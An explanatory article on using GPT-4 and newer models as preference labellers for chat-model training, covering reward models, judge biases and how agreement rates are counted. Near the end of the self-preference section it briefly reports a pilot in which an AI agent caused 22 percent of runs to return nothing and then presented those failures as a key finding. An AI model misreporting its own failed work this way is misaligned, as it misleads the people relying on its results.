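# GPT-4 as a labeller of preference data: how often it agrees with human raters, and whether disagreement means a prompt is hard

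## What is a preference label, and why was GPT-4 asked to supply it?

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build chat models, the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, collect thousands of these labels and train on them so that the model tends to give the kind of answer the labellers picked. At first people did the labelling. From 2023 many developers instead used GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had released that March. They defended the switch by citing an agreement rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 and a human rater choose the same answer. Published rates run from about 65 percent to over 85 percent.

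GPT-4 and the human therefore disagree in somewhere between one case in seven and one in three, and the rate alone is not enough to tell why. The human may have clicked carelessly, or GPT-4 may have a systematic bias. Two sensible readers may want different things from an answer. Or the prompt may be hard, so that almost anyone would struggle to tell which answer is better. Each of these causes has different consequences for a model trained on the labels.

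### From one label to a trained model

A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt a labeller picked. The labeller may be a person or a model, and the label is stored as a 0 or a 1. The prompt and its two answers are called a preference pair. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which describes a Stanford toolkit for studying how models learn from feedback, includes two answers to the prompt "What are the five most common causes of stress among people?" One is a single sentence that names work, money, relationships, health and family. The other is a numbered list that explains each cause and is several times as long.

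The label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. Somebody in a hurry might choose the one-sentence answer and somebody writing a health leaflet might choose the list, but neither label would show why. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. Some developers collect more detail, such as a score from 1 to 5 for each answer, or a position on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic used the eight-point scale in its early work but, Lambert notes, reduced the ratings to A or B for training.

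Most developers do not train the chat model on these picks directly. They first fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r, for how good the answer is. Since the labels contain comparisons and no such numbers, the fit needs an assumption that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B:

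P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, and equal scores give 0.5. If the list of stress causes scores 2 and the single sentence scores 1, the list has a 0.73 chance of being preferred; a gap of 3 would raise that to 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), summed over all pairs. A less probable label has a larger effect on the gap between the scores. With scores of 2 and 1, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.73 if the label favours the single sentence and 0.27 if it favours the list, a ratio of 2.7.

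The formula also treats a split vote as evidence that the two answers are close in quality. If seven labellers in ten pick A, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and if the vote is even, the gap is zero. The formula gives the same gap even if the answers are far apart in quality and the labellers split because they wanted different things or found the prompt too hard to judge.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chat model to raise its scores. The algorithm that Dubois and colleagues found most effective, proximal policy optimization (PPO), includes a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started. Because the reward model stands in for the labellers, a limited set of labels can guide training on many more prompts. AlpacaFarm has 10,000 prompts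 for labelled pairs and another 20,000 unlabelled prompts for this stage. Any mistake the reward model has learned from the labels also affects training on those unlabelled prompts.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It replaces r with the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability under the chat model and its probability when training began, multiplied by a constant. DPO puts this quantity into the same Bradley-Terry formula and trains the chat model to maximise the probability of the labels. Training on each label raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. DPO takes less compute than training with a separate reward model, but the labels have just as much influence.

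### Noise and bias

Label noise is random error. Suppose the list is the better answer about stress, but a labeller picks the wrong one at random a quarter of the time. The majority of three such labels is wrong about 16 percent of the time, and the majority of 25 about 0.3 percent. A reward model can get the same benefit without a vote. If a share p of careful labellers would prefer A, randomly flipping a quarter of the labels turns p into 0.25 + 0.5p, which is above one half whenever p is. The flips shrink the gap between the answers' scores but don't change which answer scores higher. Dubois and colleagues relied on this when they deliberately flipped 25 percent of their simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency.

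Bias is systematic error, and collecting more labels does not remove it. Suppose one labeller always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 600 of 1,000 pairs. A second labeller reads every answer properly but picks the wrong one at random in 40 percent of pairs. Both are right 60 percent of the time. A reward model trained on enough of the second labeller's choices will still learn which answers are better, but one trained on the first labeller's choices will learn to measure length, however many labels it gets. An accuracy or agreement rate of 60 percent does not distinguish between the two labellers.

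Dubois and colleagues found that their crowdworkers and their simulated labellers both preferred longer answers. Their starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. When they drew 16 answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the average rose to 570.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Some measurements support the claim about noise. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one label differed from the majority of three others, and found a rate of 0.35 for their crowdworkers and 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the human one mixes carelessness with real differences between people, while the other comes from asking one model repeatedly. The claim about bias is weaker. Crowdworkers who favour length are biased too, and Lambert's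 own chapter on preference data warns that human labels can pass on other biases, such as a preference for flattery. The rule probably justifies claiming only that human labels are less biased than model labels.

### Why developers turned to a model

The most obvious reason to use GPT-4 was price. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a median of $21 an hour, which came to $300 per 1,000 labels. Their simulated labellers cost $12 per 1,000, though the paper also quotes $6, so the saving was between 25-fold and 50-fold. The $12 figure is for a pool of 13 simulated labellers running on several commercial models, not GPT-4 alone. The gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent.

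Human labels were also slow to arrive. This was a problem because labels help most when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a closely related one, so a developer wants new labels each time the model changes. According to Lambert, a typical contract with a data vendor runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and one worth about $500,000 is considered small. Buyers have to book labellers for mathematics or code weeks ahead. They also expect to discard much of the early batches, because the labellers are still learning the instructions.

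Quality also varied between labellers. Dubois and colleagues gave 34 crowdworkers a 25-question qualification test and kept the 16 whose picks matched the researchers' own more than 70 percent of the time. More than half of the candidates failed, even though the bar was modest and the prompts were fairly simple.

By then, Anthropic had shown that a model could supply preference labels. Its Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was the first large documented use of AI-written labels in this kind of training, according to Lambert. Anthropic's researchers wrote a list of principles, the "constitution", then showed a language model a prompt, two answers and some of the principles, and had it pick the answer that fitted them better. The rest of the training went on as it would have with human labels. The paper also named the practice reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Models were still erratic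 judges at the time, though. Lambert says they became dependable with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is a large part of why GPT-4 became the default labeller.

The UltraFeedback dataset made the practice common. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) wrote that leading companies routinely trained on human feedback, while open-source developers rarely did because they lacked data. The human-labelled sets they could download were small or narrow. The largest in the paper's comparison, from Anthropic, had 118,263 pairs, and three others had fewer than 20,000 each. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 prompts, drew four answers to each from a pool of 17 models, and had GPT-4 score every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Ranking the answers by score gave 340,025 preference pairs. That many labels would have cost about $100,000 at AlpacaFarm's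 crowdworker rate, or about $340,000 at the low end of Lambert's 2026 prices.

To test the labels, Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone and had it predict which responses people had preferred in four older datasets. It was right 66.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 60.1 percent for the best open-source reward model tested on all four. Adding human-labelled training data raised the figure to 71.0 percent. So GPT-4's labels contained a good deal of information about what people prefer, but human labels still improved the predictions, at least for other human labels of the same kind. Lambert credits the dataset with starting the spread of DPO among open developers, who could now download preference labels and train without a reward model.

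### GPT-4 and human labellers in 2026

GPT-4 has long been overtaken by newer models and is largely withdrawn. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives March 26, 2026 as the shutdown date of the first version, gpt-4-0314. In an email to developers, reposted on the company's forum as *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI set October 23, 2026 for the next version, gpt-4-0613, and for GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI's current list gives January 14, 2027 for the later GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A researcher who doubts an agreement rate from 2023 can therefore no longer simply rerun the same pairs on the same model.

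Researchers still use the preference labels GPT-4 produced. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) studies how to pick the most useful training pairs, and its main experiments use GPT-4's UltraFeedback scores. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the original UltraFeedback pairs as the baseline for testing a better way to choose pairs. For new labels, researchers have moved on to other models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as its "gold-standard judge", so that model's picks define the right answer for everything else in the experiment. Developers used GPT-4 the same way, and in both cases it is unclear how closely the model's picks match what people would have chosen.

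Developers still use preference data from people. In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic states that it hires crowd workers for "preference selection", among other tasks, and that its training data includes material generated by other models, but it gives no proportions. Google lists "human-preference data" among the training material in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and in its public summary for Gemma 4, also without amounts. Assessors for Stanford CRFM's December 2025 *Google Transparency Report* checked whether Google states how it acquires its data, for example through human annotation or generation by models, and entered "Not disclosed".

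Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown and that companies regard their human data as a competitive advantage, which would explain why they don't disclose the balance. Developers of open models publish more. NVIDIA, for example, has trained several of its Nemotron models on a mix of human labels bought from the vendor Scale AI and feedback from language models. Some research groups send the difficult pairs to people and the rest to a model.

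## How does GPT-4 choose between two answers, and which biases does it bring?

A developer gets a label from GPT-4 by sending it an instruction, the user's prompt and the two answers in one block of text, then reading the verdict at the end of the reply. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published an instruction that others later adapted. They also built MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and used it to measure several biases in GPT-4's verdicts.

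### The procedure

Zheng and colleagues ask GPT-4 to choose the answer that better follows the user's instructions, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They don't say how to weigh these factors, so GPT-4 has no guidance when the deeper answer is less accurate. They also ask it not to let length influence the verdict, although depth and detail usually take more words. They label the answers "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" and leave out the names of the models that wrote them.

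GPT-4 then writes a short comparison and ends with a code for A, B or a tie. The comparison is optional, and it can affect the verdict only if it comes first, because GPT-4 produces text one piece at a time. In Hugging Face's *Can foundation models label data like humans?*, a 2023 experiment with 327 prompts, the researchers had GPT-4 give its rating first to keep the replies short and cheap. They later suspected that this had limited its reasoning.

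In conversations with a follow-up question, GPT-4 sometimes mixed up the assistants' earlier answers when Zheng and colleagues split the two turns into separate prompts. In one case, the user had asked for a concrete plan for "your second example". GPT-4 took the second example from the wrong assistant's list, and so marked down the assistant that had followed the request. Showing both full conversations in a single prompt made such mix-ups much rarer.

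The developer then sends the same pair again with the answers in the opposite order. If one answer wins both times, it gets the label. If the verdicts conflict, Zheng and colleagues record a tie. The repeat doubles the cost, and they mention the cheaper option of asking once with the answers in random order. GPT-4 may still favour the first answer, but each answer is equally likely to be first, so over many labels this bias adds noise without favouring either side. Reordering doesn't remove biases related to length or writing style, because those stay the same in either position.

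### Scores and soft labels

GPT-4 can also grade each answer on its own, say from 1 to 10, and the developer then picks the answer with the higher score. This takes far fewer calls when there are many answers. Grading six answers to one question takes six calls, while comparing every pair takes 30, because each of the 15 pairs is judged in both orders. Zheng and colleagues warn that separate grades may miss small differences between answers, and that grades will probably shift more than comparisons if the judge model changes.

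On the opening questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4's comparisons and its grades picked the same answer 97 percent of the time when both produced a winner. With ties included, they agreed 70 percent of the time, so nearly all of their disagreements were about whether there was a winner or a tie.

Grading answers separately avoids the effect of which answer comes first, but the order of the rubric, the list describing what each score means, can also affect the grade. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests judges for this effect by rearranging the rubric. With a five-point rubric, ten arrangements are enough to put every score in every position equally often. The same problem comes up when a prompt covers several criteria at once, since those also have to appear in some order.

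All of these methods produce a hard label, a 0 or a 1. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) used soft labels, which also record how strongly the judge preferred one answer. Their judge was PaLM 2, not GPT-4. They ended the prompt with "Preferred Response=", read the probabilities that PaLM 2 gave to "1" and "2" as the next token (the next piece of text), and rescaled the two to add up to 1. They did this with the answers in both orders and averaged the results. When they wanted a rationale, they first asked PaLM 2 to explain which answer was better, added the explanation to the prompt, and then read the probabilities.

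Averaging keeps information that the tie rule throws away. Suppose answer A gets a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, so the tie rule gives a tie, while the average gives A 0.6. A reward model trained on that soft label minimises

loss = −0.6 log P(A preferred to B) − 0.4 log P(B preferred to A)

If the label gives A a probability of 0.6, the loss is lowest when the Bradley-Terry formula gives A the same probability, which happens when the gap between the scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a hard label for A, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap widens.

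Swapping the answers' order and averaging the results doesn't fully correct the label, though. Suppose a judge without position bias would prefer answer A with probability 0.70, and the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first. A then gets 0.95 when it comes first and 0.24 when it comes second, for an average of 0.59. Under this assumption the average is always on the correct side of 0.5, but the label is much closer to a tie than it should be.

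Lee and colleagues also tried a soft version of grading. PaLM 2 rated one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and they weighted each possible score by its probability, so that an even split between 7 and 8 counted as 7.5. They used the result as the reward in reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. Soft labels of either type require token probabilities. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models from nine providers and found that most of the providers did not provide these probabilities.

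### Position bias

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues needed pairs in which neither answer had much claim to win. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice and asked GPT-4 to compare the results in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65 percent of the pairs. GPT-3.5 managed 46 percent as a judge, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, 24 percent. They then varied the prompt for GPT-4:

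| Prompt | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| Assistants renamed | 66.2% | 28.7% | 5.0% |
| Instructions shortened | 62.5% | 35.0% | 2.5% |
| Two scores in place of a verdict | 51.2% | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| Three worked examples added | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

The default prompt already asks GPT-4 to avoid position bias. The shortened version, which drops that instruction and the request for an explanation, did worse on only two of 80 questions. Adding three worked examples (one win for A, one win for B and one tie) helped far more, and the remaining conflicts split almost evenly between favouring the first answer and favouring the second. But the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive and left GPT-4's agreement with people about the same, so the researchers went back to the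 default.

Hugging Face found a worse bias with an eight-point scale, on which 1 meant a strong preference for the first answer and 8 a strong preference for the second. GPT-4's ratings clustered at 1, although the order of the answers was random. Asking for a separate score for each answer reduced the bias substantially, whereas the same change increased it in the MT-Bench test. Hugging Face had switched from a numerical scale and the MT-Bench test from a plain verdict, so the results could both be right if the eight-point scale was an especially bad format.

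The Hugging Face researchers then added a warning to the prompt that models like GPT-4 "tend to return 1", and asked GPT-4 to remove the bias. The ratings skewed towards the other end of the scale instead, though less severely, and a few came back as 0, which was not an option. The ranking of the models also changed. Vicuna, an open chat model that had been first, came third when ties were excluded. GPT-4 may have overcorrected because the warning specifically mentioned the rating 1.

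GPT-4's written explanation may not reveal position bias. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, two assistants listed etiquette rules for doing business in Japan. GPT-4 chose the first answer, saying it was more detailed and covered more topics. When the order of the answers was swapped, it gave the same reasons for choosing the other one.

The 65 percent figure comes from a deliberately difficult test. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8 percent of the time. The subject of the question mattered as well. Consistency was 86 percent on mathematics and coding but only 42 percent on writing and 36 percent on the humanities, where it is less clear what makes one answer better. (A consistent verdict on a mathematics question can still be consistently wrong.)

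Newer models show the same pattern. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) used school reading texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand, so the gap in difficulty between any two texts was known. GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66 percent of the closest quarter of pairs and 96 percent of the quarter furthest apart. Brocai and Becker argue that flipped verdicts do little harm on close pairs, as long as the developer collects both orders and counts the conflict as a tie. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood by exactly the gap between the two texts, which is nearly zero for a close pair.

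Their most extreme example is Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that gave the same verdict in both orders on only 22 percent of the school texts. A developer who asked it only once per pair would mostly get labels favouring whichever text came first. Its ranking of the texts still correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent on 78 percent. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on far-apart pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy, while overall consistency was not a statistically reliable guide to it. Both datasets came from education, so the figures may not carry over to chat.

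The direction of the bias also changes, even within one model. When GPT-5.4-mini gave conflicting verdicts, it had favoured the first text 97 percent of the time on the school texts and 3 percent on a set of student essays. GPT-4o-mini, a small successor to GPT-4, varies too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, 329 of its judgments depended on the order, and 273 of those favoured the second summary. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias with a fixed adjustment, such as a small bonus for the second answer, and has to swap or randomise the order.

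Norman and colleagues have the broadest figures on recent models. They showed 21 models each MT-Bench pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.002 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.004, so both had almost no position bias. GPT-4o was off by 0.045, the newer GPT-5.4 by 0.083, and the worst model, Qwen 3 8B, by 0.192. Repeating the question in the same order would not have exposed Qwen's bias, because it almost always gave the same verdict again.

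A low score doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts, because a judge that flips towards the first answer on some pairs and towards the second on equally many scores zero. The researchers also switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, so the newer models may be more consistent in normal use. In *FiRE* (2026), a study of translation judging, reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 were generally more consistent than the rest.

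Other 2026 studies count flips directly, and GPT-4's 35 percent from 2023 is not unusual beside their results. In *FiRE*, about a third of judgments on English-to-Chinese translations changed with the order. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests how judges rate answers containing advertisements, the average over eight models was 31 percent and the lowest was 24 percent. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports rates from 24 percent for gpt-oss-120b to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 when the judges had to pick a winner. The highest figure, 78.7 percent, is for GPT-4o-mini on one dataset in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).

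### Length bias

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by padding answers. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding any information, and inserted the reworded version before the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. A judge failed if it picked the padded answer over the original. GPT-4 failed on 2 of the 23 (8.7 percent), while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 (91.3 percent).

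GPT-4 did much better, but the test only covered padding by repetition, which is easy to spot once a judge compares the items. Answers are more often long because they contain extra material, some of it useful and some of it wrong or irrelevant.

In one of Hugging Face's examples, the prompt asked for the genre of the novel *Love in the Time of Cholera*. A person had answered "Fiction". Koala, an open chat model, had written a paragraph that mentioned romance and magical realism but wrongly described the heroine, Fermina Daza, as a man. GPT-4 gave the paragraph the strongest rating available and called it more detailed and accurate. Many readers would also choose the paragraph, because "Fiction" is barely an answer, but they would not choose it for its accuracy. The Hugging Face researchers concluded that GPT-4's ratings were heavily biased against concise, correct answers.

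Good answers are often longer than bad ones, so a judge that usually picks the longer answer is not necessarily biased. Length-controlled methods try to separate quality from length by adjusting for the difference in length. Lee and colleagues adjusted their own results this way because their trained models wrote longer answers than the model they started from, and the human evaluators might have been rewarding length. The trained models still came out ahead. On a further dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, the correction left no meaningful improvement, whether the models were trained on human labels or PaLM 2's.

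Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges for length bias by measuring the correlation between the difference in length of two answers and the judge's verdict. They took this measure from Length-controlled AlpacaEval, a 2024 attempt to remove length bias from automatic judges. The correlation was below 0.011 for every judge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They take this as a sign that length bias has fallen a great deal since 2023.

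That conclusion seems too strong for this measure. The correlation does not account for quality, so it is not equivalent to padding an answer and checking whether the verdict changes. The researchers compare it with larger figures from 2023, but those are shares of variance from other experiments and are not on the same scale. They note that they used one prompt and one definition of length, and they do not claim that the bias has gone. Recent judges show little sign of simply picking the longer answer on MT-Bench. It is less clear whether they favour an answer that is longer because of plausible but unnecessary detail.

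### Preference for its own or similar text

If GPT-4 favours its own text, or text by models trained to imitate it, its labels will favour those models over others. Zheng and colleagues tested for this by comparing the win rates of six models under different judges and under human raters. GPT-4's answers won 10 percent more often when GPT-4 judged them than when people did. Claude-v1's answers won 25 percent more often when Claude-v1 judged them, and GPT-3.5 showed no preference for its own.

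They did not treat this as proof of self-preference because the data were limited, the differences were small, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. A better experiment would have compared the same answer written in GPT-4's style and in another model's, but they saw no easy way to change an answer's style without also changing its quality.

Hugging Face found something similar for models related to GPT-4. The researchers added answers by trained human writers to the comparison, and GPT-4 ranked them behind Vicuna, Koala and OpenAssistant and ahead of Dolly. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, and the researchers suggested that GPT-4 was rewarding a style that such models had picked up from OpenAI's. This is plausible, but the human answers were also short, with a median of 42 tokens, so length bias could have produced much of the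 same ranking. People might not have ranked the human-written answers higher either, since the human raters' ranking did not include them.

Later studies tried to hold quality constant. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a "gold" judgment of that answer from another source, and counts only the excess as bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), on medical questions, compares the ranks that different judges give to the same answer. If a model's answers are good, the other judges should rank them highly too, so the model's own high ranking doesn't count as bias.

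Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that a gold judgment is not enough. The cases that count as bias are those in which the judge picks its own answer although the other one is better. But a judge that got a question wrong will often be unsure which answer to that question is right, and it may pick its own more or less by chance. They therefore added a control. For each such case they took an answer by a third model that was also worse than the alternative, and asked the judge to compare that one instead. Self-preference is then the difference

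Δs = s(own answer) − s(third model's answer)

where s is the probability that the judge picks the answer over the same, better alternative. If the judge is merely confused, both terms will be about equally high and Δs will be close to zero.

They reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and the control accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original method would have reported. For GPT-4 the result reversed. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries a 49 percent chance of winning, but it gave inferior summaries by other models a chance about 18 points higher. On a second set the difference was 23 points, also against its own text. The samples are small, at 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 rather than people judged which summary was better. Still, these results make it hard to treat the 10 percent in the MT-Bench study as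 evidence that GPT-4 favours itself.

Some self-preference remained after the control in other models, and the larger ones tended to have more of it. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Llama-3.3-70B was 23 points more likely to pick its own wrong answer than another model's, and Qwen2.5-72B was 19 points more likely. Asking the judge to reason step by step did not reliably reduce self-preference, and seemed to increase it in Qwen models. It is more practical to take the label from models that wrote neither answer. Roytburg and colleagues used a majority of three unrelated models as the reference for some of their tests, though they note that such a panel can have other biases.

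The models may overrate their own text because they favour it, or because they cannot see what makes the human work better. In the second case, they would probably overrate another model's output just as much. An earlier round of the same project makes this second explanation believable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

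## What does an agreement rate measure?

An agreement rate is the share of preference pairs on which two labellers give the same label. When several people have voted on the same pair, a researcher has to decide whose vote to use. Zheng and colleagues draw one rater at random for each pair, so GPT-4's agreement with people is the probability that its vote matches that rater's. Human-human agreement is the probability that two different raters' votes match. This definition still leaves several choices open, and they can change the rate by ten percentage points or more on the same votes.

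### One set of votes, six agreement rates

In this invented example, three people and a model vote on eight pairs of answers. The model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. Within each pair, "A" always refers to the same answer, regardless of its position in the prompt.

| Pair | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Model, original order | Model, swapped order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
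| 1 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | A | A |
| 5 | B | A | B | B | B |
| 6 | A | B | B | A | A |
| 7 | A | A | tie | A | B |
| 8 | tie | tie | B | B | A |

| Method of counting | Matches | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count ties as a label, and turn conflicting verdicts into ties | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Turn conflicting verdicts into ties, then drop all ties | 14 of 18 | 78% |
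| Use only the original order, and drop people's ties | 17 of 21 | 81% |
| Use only the swapped order, and drop people's ties | 14 of 21 | 67% |
| Compare with the majority label, and drop all ties | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Keep only pairs on which all three people agree | 9 of 9 | 100% |

Agreement of 71 percent with ties counted is more impressive than 78 percent with ties dropped, because it is further above chance. A judge that guessed evenly among A, B and a tie would match a person 33 percent of the time, and one that guessed between A and B would match 50 percent of the time. So 71 percent is 38 points above chance, and 78 percent is only 28. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agrees with people 66 percent of the time with ties and 85 percent without. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes judging prompts that force a winner, prompts that allow a tie, and prompts that separate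 "both good" from "both bad".

On pairs 7 and 8 the model's verdict changes with the order of the answers. Asking only once gives 81 or 67 percent agreement, depending on the order. Counting the conflicting verdicts as ties and dropping them gives 78 percent, but this can make an erratic judge look better than it is, because it removes the pairs on which the judge was unreliable. Zheng and colleagues also compared how often different judges agreed with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two anonymous models. GPT-3.5's agreement rate was 4 points below GPT-4's when they left out ties and 10 points below when they counted them.

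The choice between one person and a majority label matters on pair 4, where the people voted A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairings of raters matches, so human-human agreement is 1/3. The model voted A, which matches 2/3 of the people. Zheng and colleagues use the same example to warn that human-human agreement can look low beside a model's agreement with people.

A model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other just by always choosing the more popular answer, and collecting more data doesn't remove this advantage. Suppose that on each pair, two-thirds of all possible raters would choose the same answer. Two random raters would then agree 56 percent of the time (4/9 + 1/9), while the model would agree with a random rater 67 percent of the time.

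A majority label is less noisy than one person's vote, which is why the model's rate rises to 83 percent in the example. For a fair comparison, a person should also be scored against a pooled label. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 400 descriptions of code changes. Six volunteers had rated how well each description explained the reason for the change. Agreement was measured with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.75 against the volunteers' median rating, and the volunteers scored 0.69 against one another, so GPT-4 seemed better than a person. But a volunteer scored 0.78 against the median of the other five.

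A majority label also treats a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote alike. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) recommend that, in most situations, evaluators compare the model with one rater at a time and average the results. They make an exception when a right answer exists and a mistake on an obvious case does no more harm than one on a borderline case. Even then, they prefer the confirmed right answer to a vote when it is available.

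Filtering has the largest effect in the example. Keeping only the unanimous pairs gives an agreement rate of 100 percent. Researchers may have good reason to filter, since a split vote is a poor standard for judging a labeller, but the result then describes only the clear cases. Keeping only the pairs that divide people distorts the comparison in the other direction. If two people split on a pair, their agreement on it is zero, but any third labeller who picks a winner must match exactly one of them. A labeller choosing at random would therefore average 50 percent agreement with the two people, who have 0 percent agreement with each other.

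He et al. found the same effect in ratings of code summaries. GPT-4 Turbo seemed to outperform human raters on summaries that had divided them. When the researchers put one human rater in the model's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed, that rater also seemed to outperform the other two, and by a wider margin than the model had.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa rescales an agreement rate so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

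κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Kappa is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the agreement rate and c is the rate at which two labellers would agree if they voted independently, each choosing A and B as often as they actually do. If a person chooses A for 60 percent of pairs and a model for 70 percent, c is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.54. If both choose A half the time, c is 0.5, so an agreement rate of 70 percent gives a kappa of 0.4 and 80 percent gives 0.6.

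Kappa matters most when one label is much more common than the other. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026), three doctoral students classified 100 texts for each of 14 political science tasks. They agreed 90 percent of the time on whether a text concerned commercial issues and 72 percent of the time on a gun control task. Yet alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does, was slightly lower for commercial issues (0.37) than for gun control (0.41). Few texts counted as commercial, so the students would often have agreed on "no" by chance.

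With preference pairs, a developer can balance the labels by randomising which answer comes first. If people then choose the first answer half the time, chance agreement c is 0.5 however often the model chooses it. Without ties, kappa is then 2a − 1, where a is the agreement rate, so it adds no information. Kappa can be misleading without this balancing. RewardBench, a set of pairs with known preferred answers, always lists the preferred answer first. In that order, c would equal the model's agreement rate, and even a judge that was right 95 percent of the time would get a kappa of zero. Norman and colleagues avoided this by shuffling the answers.

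Norman and colleagues also report that GPT-4o's agreement on MT-Bench was 83 percent while its kappa was only 0.45, and they take such gaps as a measure of how far raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. Chance agreement explains only part of this gap, because 83 percent agreement with two balanced labels gives a kappa of 0.66. Ties probably explain the rest, because they left pairs with human ties out of the agreement rate but apparently kept them in for kappa. On RewardBench, which has no ties, GPT-4o's agreement was 88.3 percent and its kappa was 0.745, close to the 0.766 expected with balanced labels.

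*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, makes a similar mistake. It cites a case with 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.59 to show how kappa falls when one label dominates, but perfectly balanced labels would give almost the same kappa.

The chance term also depends on what a researcher assumes about the labellers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compares kappa with Scott's pi, which assumes both labellers choose each label at the same rate and estimates that rate from their combined votes. Suppose a person chooses the first answer half the time, a model chooses it 70 percent of the time, and they agree on 70 percent of pairs. Kappa is then 0.40 and pi is 0.375.

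### The ceiling set by human error

Neither kappa nor pi corrects for mistakes in the human labels. Suppose every pair has a better answer, each person picks it with probability p, and people's mistakes are independent. Two people agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, and taking the larger root because people should do better than a coin, gives

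p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

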